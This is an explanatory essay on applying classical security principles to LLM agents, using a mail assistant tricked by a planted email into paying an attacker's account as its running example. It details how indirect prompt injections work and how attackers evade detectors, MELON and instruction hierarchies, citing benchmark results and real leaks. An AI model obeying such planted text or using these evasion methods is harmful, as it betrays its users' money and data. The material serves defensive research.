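# Applying Classical Security Principles to LLM Systems: Input Validation, Least Privilege, Complete Mediation and Separation of Privilege

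## The four principles, and what changes when a language model chooses the actions

A large language model takes in a sequence of words and produces words that plausibly follow. Developers can give the model a list of functions, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or making a bank transfer, and a surrounding program carries out whichever function the model requests. The model and the program together are usually called an agent. The same model reads emails, web pages and documents written by strangers and chooses the agent's next action, so a stranger can sometimes include text that makes the agent act on the stranger's behalf instead of the user's.

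Computer security has long had rules for programs that outsiders can influence, and four of them are directly relevant to agents. Input validation means that a program checks incoming data against explicit criteria before using it. Least privilege means that a program has no more authority than its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, every time. Separation of privilege means that a sensitive act needs two independent approvals. Operating systems, browsers and phones rely on some version of these rules. It is less clear whether the rules remain as effective when a language model chooses the actions, and the answer differs from rule to rule.

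### An agent, an inbox and an invoice

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A tool is one of the functions on the model's list, and a tool call is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The model's context, the text it receives as input, starts with the developer's instructions, the tool documentation and the user's request. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, the runtime (the ordinary program around the model) executes the function and appends the result to the context. The model then processes the whole context again, including the new result, and writes its next step. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer, and no human has to look at the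 steps in between.

Suppose a user tells a mail assistant to find the invoice from the office's paper supplier and pay it. The assistant has tools to search the mailbox, open a message, open an attachment, send a message and make a bank transfer. The invoice, for 480 euros, is in the inbox with the supplier's account number on it. In a normal run, the assistant searches for the supplier's name, opens the message, reads the amount and account number, makes the transfer and reports back.

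Now an attacker sends the same user an email. The attacker knows the user's address but has no password and no access to the assistant. The email names the supplier, so the agent's search will return it. It also contains a note to any assistant that handles the mailbox, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the open invoice should be paid to a different account. The runtime appends this message to the context like any other search result. If the model then fills in the attacker's account number, the 480 euros go to the attacker, even though nobody broke into any system and the mail server, the runtime and the bank all worked as their builders intended.

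This is prompt injection, in which text planted in what a model reads makes the model act on the attacker's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the attacker never talks to the model and only leaves text where the agent will find it. This is the kind that matters for a mail assistant. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, trust the user and the agent's own software but distrust everything a tool returns, because an adversary may have written it and the agent cannot tell from the text alone.

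The same researchers distinguish two things an attacker may want. One is a call to a tool that the user's task never needed, as when the attacker uses the planted note to try to make the agent forward the mailbox to an outside address. The other is a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments, as in the invoice case, where the user did ask for a payment and only the account number is wrong. Removing the tool for sending mail would stop the forwarding, but the 480 euros would still go to the wrong account.

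### Three rules from 1975

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Nobody then knew how to build such a system without flaws, and testers had bypassed the protections of many general-purpose machines. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. They described the principles as warnings, and wrote that a designer who violated one should treat the violation as a symptom of possible trouble and review the design.

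Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the idea to the military's need-to-know rule. In the mail assistant, an agent with an invoice to pay would have no tool for sending mail, and perhaps could pay only that supplier.

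Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls it the primary underpinning of the protection system and applies it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The paper also draws two consequences from the principle that cause more difficulty for agents than the principle itself.

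The designers must have a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. Shared computers in 1975 did this with passwords and with hardware that kept users' programs apart. The bank can easily establish that the transfer request came from the mail assistant, but it needs to know whether the account number came from the supplier or from somebody else, and the request doesn't include that information.

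The other consequence concerns reusing the results of earlier checks, which programmers like to do because checking takes time. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to examine any such proposal sceptically, because when authority changes, the system has to update every stored result. They worried, for example, about an owner revoking a user's access to a file while the user still has it open. An "always allow" button creates a similar problem today. If a user presses it for bank transfers during a harmless task on Monday, the stored approval will still apply when the planted email arrives on Thursday.

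The paper took the principle of separation of privilege from R. Needham, who had pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and more flexible than one that needs only one. Once the lock exists, different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes and the procedures for firing a nuclear weapon work this way. Prompt injection is a form of deception, and if an agent's transfers also require the user to confirm the payee on their phone, fooling the model is not enough for a stranger to take the money.

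Privilege separation, which is different from separation of privilege despite the similar name, means splitting a program so that the part exposed to attackers has little authority. For example, a mail assistant might use one model with no tools to read emails and another model, which never sees their text, to choose payments. This applies least privilege inside the program, but it doesn't require a second approval, so the model that chooses payments may still be able to make them alone. A developer can also require two approvals for payments without splitting the program, and the two methods work well together.

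### Input validation and the mixing of code and data

Input validation is not among the eight principles of 1975 and grew out of a different problem. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces one root of software vulnerabilities to the basic design of the digital computer, which stores instructions and data in the same memory. A processor cannot determine from the bits alone whether they were meant as a program or as data, such as a photograph. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved room for, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, and the processor can then run the attacker's bytes as instructions.

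SQL injection is the same problem at a higher level. SQL is the language programs use to communicate with databases. A web shop might build its query by pasting whatever a visitor types between quotation marks in an SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by another command, the quotation mark ends the quoted text early and the database runs the visitor's command. According to David C, an innocent-looking field on a web page could let an attacker extract or alter a whole database this way.

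Engineers responded by checking input and, more effectively, by separating data from instructions. Modern hardware lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but never both at once, so bytes that arrive from outside cannot run as a program. Databases added prepared statements, which fix the command before any data arrives. But attackers got around the memory rule by stringing together pieces of code already in executable memory, and SQL injection kept spreading until about 2010, according to David C, before better defaults made it rare.

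Checking data is different from separating it from instructions. In the invoice example, a payment tool should check that the account number has the right length and check digits, but the attacker's account number is valid and will pass. The user needs a guarantee that the sentence around the number cannot steer the agent, which is the kind of separation that memory protection gives a processor.

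### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Complete mediation needs a component that checks every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes the standard arrangement. An untrusted system sends requests across a boundary to a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each one according to a policy that explicitly states which actions and data flows are allowed. The reference monitor may consist of several pieces, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy on the network connection, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action and cannot be bypassed.

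The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security to hold. In an agent, it includes the underlying operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. The paper excludes the model and recommends that engineers treat it as an operating system treats an ordinary process, as something that may request anything at any time. It also calls for the security argument to hold for any model. The tools are mostly outside the trusted computing base as well.

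A tool call is only text until the runtime executes it, so a model that writes "transfer 480 euros to the attacker's account" has not yet done any harm. If the reference monitor refuses the call, no security violation has taken place, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. Placing the model outside the trusted base therefore means that defenders don't have to depend on it to resist manipulation, though a model that is harder to fool still helps by reducing the number of malicious calls the monitor has to catch.

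This approach has two drawbacks. First, a monitor can enforce its policy correctly and still allow an attack if the policy is wrong. If the policy for the mail assistant is "payments under 1,000 euros are allowed", the monitor will allow the attacker's transfer. Second, policies are laborious to write, so developers may be tempted to have a second language model judge whether each action seems safe. That model then becomes part of the trusted computing base even though an attacker can manipulate its judgments, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects the arrangement as unsatisfactory for that reason. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line, which nobody can do with a language model.

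### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The mail assistant's problem has a well-known precedent. *The Confused Deputy*, published by Norm Hardy in 1988, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In the story, Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into something the machine can run) in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. The compiler needed permission to write in SYSX to do this, so the staff gave it that permission, which they called a "home files license".

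The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and somebody with proper access might want output there. It could refuse BILL in particular, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and the compiler would need a change whenever anyone added another. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the staff granted the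 licence, which made it wrong even though no line had changed.

He traced the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. Users lent it their own authority by running it, and the company had given it authority over SYSX. It used the company's authority when writing statistics and should have used the user's when writing debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use. He therefore called it a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

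Tymshare first added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using. This was not enough because some applications needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only thing that needed protecting. Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. The user would then give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler, so the attack could not start.

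*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy formally. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an object and a right over it, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when (o, r) is not in Priv(U) for some user U but is in Priv(D) for a deputy D, and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of a request from U. The compiler example fits this definition, with BILL as o and writing as r.

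The mail assistant fits the definition with some adjustment. The deputy is the agent, and the privilege is making transfers from the user's bank account. But U is now a third party who never runs the program. At Tymshare, the user who ran the program tricked it into misusing the company's authority, whereas the agent's authority comes from its user. The third party also doesn't send a request in the ordinary sense, so the definition applies only if a sentence in the body of an email counts as a request. A language model can treat it as one.

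*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has. An example is an employee who asks a company assistant for everybody's salaries and gets them because the assistant can open the personnel database. The invoice attack doesn't fit this definition, since the user has every right to pay people. *Silent Egress* (2026) keeps the wider usage but distinguishes the agent's case, where it is unclear what the master wanted, from Hardy's, where it was unclear which master the deputy was serving. This seems right for the invoice attack, because the agent acts for the user throughout and the attacker misleads it about which account the user would want to pay.

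It also explains why capabilities would only partly protect the mail assistant. The user would be safe if they could grant a capability to pay one specific account, but they do not know the account number. It is on the invoice, and finding it is part of the assistant's task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not mention that the original task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential. It can authenticate the caller but cannot determine that a stranger's email caused the call.

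David C draws the most pessimistic conclusion. He argues that an ordinary confused deputy is a bug that can be fixed, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the sensible course is to reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion. This is an unproven judgement about where the technology is going, but it follows from properties of language models that researchers can examine.

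### What the agent changes

The most important of these properties is that the model receives all text as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes language. System instructions, the user's request, tool documentation and the attacker's email are all part of that sequence. Developers use special tags to separate the user's words from a tool's output, and they train the model to give the parts different weight. However, the model may not rely on the tags to identify the source of a piece of text.

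Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this by wrapping identical passages of neutral web text in the tags for five roles (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool output). They trained simple classifiers to recognise from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Since the wording was the same in every case, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The scores depended almost entirely on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the tags. Passages that the model had written as private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, they scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as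 user text.

The internal measurement also correlated with behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but in a more direct test, the researchers reworded planted text to keep its argument and remove the style of a trusted role, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

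In a test by Ye and colleagues where an agent had to summarise a web page, plain planted commands worked only 0 to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they worked 26% of the time. But text written to resemble a more trusted role succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts across the same models. The researchers infer that the models have memorised what familiar attacks look like but have not learned to recognise where text comes from. If so, the model cannot provide the foolproof identification of sources that complete mediation requires, so developers will have to build it outside the model.

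Forbidding the model to act on anything it finds in a document would not work either, because following new instructions is part of its task. Tool documentation consists of instructions. A genuine invoice may contain the line "quote reference 7731 with your payment", and the user wants the agent to comply. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load additional code while they run, as browsers do with almost every page. Browsers restrict what the new code can access and can usually identify the address it came from. An agent's restrictions on new instructions are at best probabilistic, and it has little reliable information about where those instructions came from.

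The second change is that the model's behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a memory protection that works most of the time. A monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests can still be beaten, because the attacker chooses the requests. If each of 100 planted emails had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds would be about 63%, and a real attacker does better by keeping what works and revising the rest. Making the model deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can vary the input. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished mechanisms that prevent mistakes from those that provide protection. A mechanism that prevents mistakes can be very useful but have little value against a person who sets out to get round it.

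An agent also has no fixed program. A phone app does a known set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can review the list before installing the app. A mail assistant might pay an invoice at ten o'clock and rearrange a meeting at eleven. Nobody can say in advance what least privilege is for the assistant, because each task is defined only when the user types a request, and the request leaves out most of the details. A person or a system has to derive the permissions from each request.

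Lastly, little separates an agent's intention from its action. A conventional computer has layers between the two where checks can be made. For example, the operating system decides which program may write to which folder, and the browser decides which website receives which cookie. An agent turns "pay the supplier" directly into a tool call, or in some designs into mouse clicks and shell commands. A policy about suppliers is hard to enforce at the level of clicks, and restricting clicks doesn't establish whether the supplier gets paid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which a planted instruction in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and include them in a call to `ping`, a command that tests whether a server responds. Looking up the server's name was enough to send the keys to the attacker. Many commands that could send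 data to unknown domains required human approval, but `ping` did not.

### AgentDojo and its two measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely adopted common test for claims about defences. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and invented data, with marked places where an attacker could plausibly have put text. A user task is a request such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs.

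For each task, the researchers wrote ordinary code that inspects the environment before and after the run to determine whether the goal was met. Grading with a language model would have taken less work, but an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the grader.

The two main scores are utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Neither is much use without the other, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found a milder form of this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. No attack succeeded under the benchmark's default instructions, but the agent had often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. The test measured resistance to attack only after the experimenters told the model that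 it had enough information and should not ask for clarification.

Researchers also report utility under attack, but they define it differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task only if the agent completes it without any adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* (2026) describes the measure as success on the user's task under injection and notes that it can overlap with attack success, so an agent that pays the supplier and then also pays the attacker could score on both. Definitions of a successful attack vary too. The benchmark's own check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal with the right arguments, while *Render Before Reading* adds a looser count that includes botched attempts.

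Version 1.2.1 of the benchmark, which much recent work uses, has 949 pairs: 560 in the workspace, 144 in the bank, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. The overall score therefore mostly reflects the workspace's office tasks, and the bank, which most resembles the invoice case, contributes about 15% of it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on all 949 pairs with no defence. The model completed 83% of tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, and the attacks succeeded 58% of the time.

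Such figures depend on the attack as much as on the agent. In the original experiments with GPT-4o, one standard attack succeeded 45.8% of the time, but only 23.2% when the planted message addressed the user by the wrong name. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider weak attacks the most serious flaw of existing benchmarks, ahead of the implementation bugs and faulty success metrics they also found. A defence can score well just by recognising the benchmark's stock phrases. Results against adaptive attacks count for more, because the attacker designs these with knowledge of the defence or, with less effort, keeps revising the text according to what gets through.

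Ma and colleagues built that less demanding variant on top of AgentDojo. Their attacker sees only whether an injection worked and uses a language model to rewrite it in response. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter built to detect injected text, stopped all the fixed attacks but let 28% of the rewritten ones succeed. They also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more open, and most often when the user names no action and defers to the document's instructions. The invoice request belongs in their middle category because the user has named the action but the agent must get the amount and the account number from the inbox.

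## Input validation: what can and cannot be checked in text

Before the mail assistant can pay the paper supplier, it has to read a few values (480 euros, an account number, perhaps a due date) and the prose around them. An ordinary program can check the values, but nobody has found a reliable way to check the prose. The fix that made SQL injection rare helps explain why.

### Why a prepared statement works

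The web shop described earlier might look up a customer's balance by the name the visitor types. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, uses the input `tom' or '1'='1` as its example attack. When the shop pastes this input into its query, the condition becomes `user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`. The second half is true of every row, so the database returns every customer's balance.

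With a prepared statement, the shop's program first sends the query with a gap in it: `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`. The database parses this text (works out its grammatical structure) and finds one column to fetch, one table to search and one comparison with a single value. The *PREPARE* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, places parsing at this stage, with planning and execution later, when the program supplies the value. The database has therefore fixed the command's structure before the visitor's text arrives. It puts the whole string, including the quotation marks and the word "or", into the gap, looks for a customer with that name, and finds none.

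The manual recommends prepared statements mainly because they save time when a program runs the same query repeatedly. They also prevent injection through the values supplied to them, because the database parses the query before it receives those values. The database doesn't have to recognise an attack, so the wording of the attacker's string makes no difference.

A placeholder in a parameterized query can hold only a value, not part of the query's structure, such as a table name or sort direction. When a visitor has to influence the structure, OWASP recommends that the program translate the visitor's choice into one of a few names already written in the code and reject anything else. This problem is harder for an agent's developer, because the user often wants a document to influence what the agent does next, and nobody can list the possibilities beforehand.

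### A prompt has no parsing step

A prompt template with the user's request at the top and a gap for the email can look like a prepared statement, but nothing parses the template before the email arrives. The runtime joins the two into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes each new token from the whole sequence. If the model distinguishes instructions from other text, it does so with the attacker's words already in the sequence, and those words can change the result.

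David C argues against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection because databases and language models handle instructions differently. A database executes instructions and stores or uses data, so a fix can enforce the distinction. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. He worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably keeps instructions and data apart.

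As substitutes for input validation, developers mark which text is data, train models to give some sources more weight than others, and try to detect injected text.

### Detectors, markers and trained models

A detector is a separate classifier between the tool and the agent. It scores how much the text a tool returns, such as the body of an email, resembles an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the runtime withholds the text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the well-known detectors are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

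An attacker can get past a detector by writing text that resembles ordinary business messages. One text that succeeded in experiments posed as a note about company policy, which required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a particular file. The note did not mention ignoring instructions, and a real company might have a similar rule. A detector strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine messages. Lists of forbidden phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword a sentence to avoid them.

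Some detectors test a text's effect on the model instead of its appearance. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise whatever the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the planted text, and MELON flags it. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the design could add a condition to the planted text telling any system that was only summarising the file to skip the instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, attacks developed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks developed with that knowledge succeeded 95% of the time.

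Delimiters mark where the email begins and ends in the prompt, usually with a warning that the text inside is untrusted. Researchers call this spotlighting. How much the markers affect the output still depends on the model. A related measure, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the email to keep the model on task. Both work poorly against text that presents the attacker's task as a step in the user's task. In one attack that defeated sandwiching, the planted text claimed that the agent had to validate a credential before it could write to a channel, and the "validation" was inviting an outsider to the workspace. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much here, because the planted text presents the invitation as part of fulfilling that request.

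Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested such measures against injections written in the ordinary prose of financial, legal and general documents. The attacks aimed to change the agent's conclusion, for example from a medium-high investment risk to a low one. Markers reduced the attacks' success rate from 14% to 7% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but made no difference on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, where the rate stayed at 22 to 23%. Having another model paraphrase the document before the agent read it was the most consistent measure, reducing the rate to between 3% and 10% on the three models tested. These experiments were small, with 90 trials behind each figure, and the attacker did not write the texts with paraphrasing in mind. Financial documents remained the most vulnerable, with up to 13% of attacks succeeding after the paraphrase.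 Paraphrasing would also be a poor fit for the invoice case, because a faithful paraphrase of "we have changed banks, please pay this account" still contains the new account number.

Training is the most ambitious substitute. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the instruction hierarchy, in which developers assign privilege levels to system text, developer text, user messages and tool output, then train the model to follow the higher level when two instructions conflict. The input is still the same sequence of tokens, with tags for the roles, and the ranking is a learned behavior inside the model. An attacker can evade it by imitating a more trusted source, which exploits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. In one example from *GPT-Red*, a planted search result imitated the agent's private reasoning and cited an invented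 policy. The agent treated the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that sent out simulated user data.

The hierarchy also applies only where instructions conflict. In the invoice attack, the user asks for a payment but doesn't name an account, so no higher-level instruction contradicts the account number in the email.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Ten of the defences dealt mainly with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

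The researchers used four attack methods: using the model's gradients to find promising changes to the text, training an attacking model with reinforcement learning, automated search, and human competitors. They used the last two against agents. In the search, a language model proposes several versions of a planted text, and the system runs the agent on a simulated AgentDojo task with each version inserted. Another model scores from 1 to 10 how close the agent came to carrying out the attacker's goal, and the first model uses the scores and the agent's output to write new versions. The search covered 80 scenarios from the office, travel and Slack environments, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The researchers left out the banking environment as less realistic for current agents, so the results include no direct test of payments.

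The table shows Nasr and colleagues' results for the search. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. The fixed attack is a standard text included with AgentDojo. The median includes only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Utility | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
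| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting did not reduce utility, but it gave almost no protection on Gemini. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios, while the fixed attack never succeeded. Testing with the fixed attack alone would therefore have made the model look safe. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, an open model trained specifically to resist injection, succeeded 96%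 of the time under the search, compared with a reported 2% for fixed attacks.

More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email lacks. Their search used the agent's output after every attempt and, against detectors, the confidence score too. Someone who emails a mail assistant may never learn what happened to the message, but can often buy the same product and practise on a private copy. The researchers also excluded defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because those defences would have blocked the attack by design in most of the scenarios. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a model to recognise malicious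 text, but they don't show what happens when a developer restricts what the text can influence.

### Hardened models in 2026

Any single attempt is much less likely to succeed against the best recent models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with government AI institutes and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, programming and operating a graphical interface. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times (about 3% of attempts), with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

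This lower figure is not directly comparable with the 90% and more in the earlier study, because the two studies count different things. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, whereas the earlier study's search results show how many scenarios had a successful attack within 800 attempts. These measures can differ widely. In the MELON challenge, from the human part of the earlier study, only 1 to 2% of submissions against GPT-5 succeeded, whether or not the defence was on.

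Attackers in the competition could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work. But anybody could enter, and a small number of skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, so an average over all entrants may understate what an expert can do. Some attack strategies also worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, which makes practising on other scenarios or models more useful to an attacker.

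OpenAI has since trained attacking and defending models together. In each round, Wallace and colleagues take a task, such as searching the web or editing files, and choose a place where an outsider could plausibly have put text. The attacking model, GPT-Red, writes text for that place, tries it on the defending model and revises it. The training rewards the attacker for a valid success and the defender for resisting the attack and still finishing the user's task. It used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

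GPT-Red found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5, and it succeeded in more of the 2025 competition's scenarios than the human participants did. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model against prompt injection so far, but write that robustness "remains far from solved". This is OpenAI's assessment of its own model. Outside testing continues, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the Gray Swan competition up to August 2026 and a public bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

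### A small failure rate over many attempts

If a defence fails on 1% of attempts, the probability that it stops all 100 of 100 independent attempts is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore about 0.63, which is the 63% mentioned earlier. For a failure rate of p and n independent attempts, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Dziemian and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.5% for the strongest model. At that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and better than even odds after 139. At 8.5%, ten attempts would give a 59% chance. A tenfold improvement, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the number of attempts needed for even odds from 69 to 693. This is real progress against a person who has to type each message, but much less of an obstacle to an attacker who uses a program to write and send them.

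Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Resending a text that has already failed adds little to that chance. Differences between targets can also lower it. Suppose that attacks never succeed against half of all mailboxes and succeed 2% of the time against the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a mailbox chosen at random would succeed at least once with a probability of only about 43%. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts against every model, so the participants did not run out of working attacks as the competition went on. The count pools many people and scenarios, so it doesn't establish the odds for any one target.

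An attacker who only wants money also doesn't need to persist with one victim. If each email has a 1% chance of success, sending one to each of 100 users gives one expected success, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### Where validation works

Input validation works when someone can write down what an acceptable value looks like. The amount on the invoice must be a positive number in euros, with at most two decimal places, and perhaps below a limit the user has set. The due date must be a real date. The account number must have the right length for its country and correct check digits. A program can test all of this the same way every time and reject any value that fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting a bad value rather than guessing how to fix it.

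Restricting the type of a value also limits what an attacker can put in it. OWASP advises programmers to convert user input to a number, a date, a true-or-false value or an item from a fixed list wherever they can, because the result can no longer contain SQL code. Similarly, a numeric field that holds 480.00 cannot also hold a sentence about a change of bank. A payment reference field is much safer if it accepts only eight digits than if it accepts any text.

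The runtime can apply such rules to the model's tool calls. It compares each call with a schema, a formal description of the fields a tool accepts and the type of each field, and refuses a call that doesn't fit. This is possible because a tool call, unlike a prompt, has a defined structure that an ordinary program can parse. But the model has already read the email by then, and although the schema restricts the form of the call, the email can still influence which valid call the model makes. Preventing that would require a second model to read the email and pass only typed values to the model that chooses actions.

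There is no comparable rule for the email's prose. An email can legitimately contain any English sentence, including "our bank details have changed", which real suppliers sometimes write. A program can cap the length, remove invisible characters and reject broken files, but the planted message would still pass. A well-formed value can also be false. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists injected data separately from injected instructions, and one of its examples is an attacker who supplies the value of a sensitive financial parameter.

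Output checks are more promising when the text goes to a program with a fixed grammar. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a command-line tool whose model produced terminal escape codes, character sequences that a terminal executes instead of displaying. An attacker could plant a prompt that made the model print codes to change the user's clipboard or leak data. Because these sequences have a known form, a filter can remove the dangerous ones before the text reaches the terminal, without determining whether anyone fooled the model.

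An attack on DeepSeek's web platform shows why the check belongs on the model's output. The attacker hid a browser script in an uploaded text file by encoding it in base64, which writes any data as plain letters and digits. A filter that scanned the file for scripts would have missed it. The model decoded the script, the user's browser ran it, and the script sent the user's login token to the attacker. If the platform had displayed the model's answer strictly as text, the browser would not have run the script.

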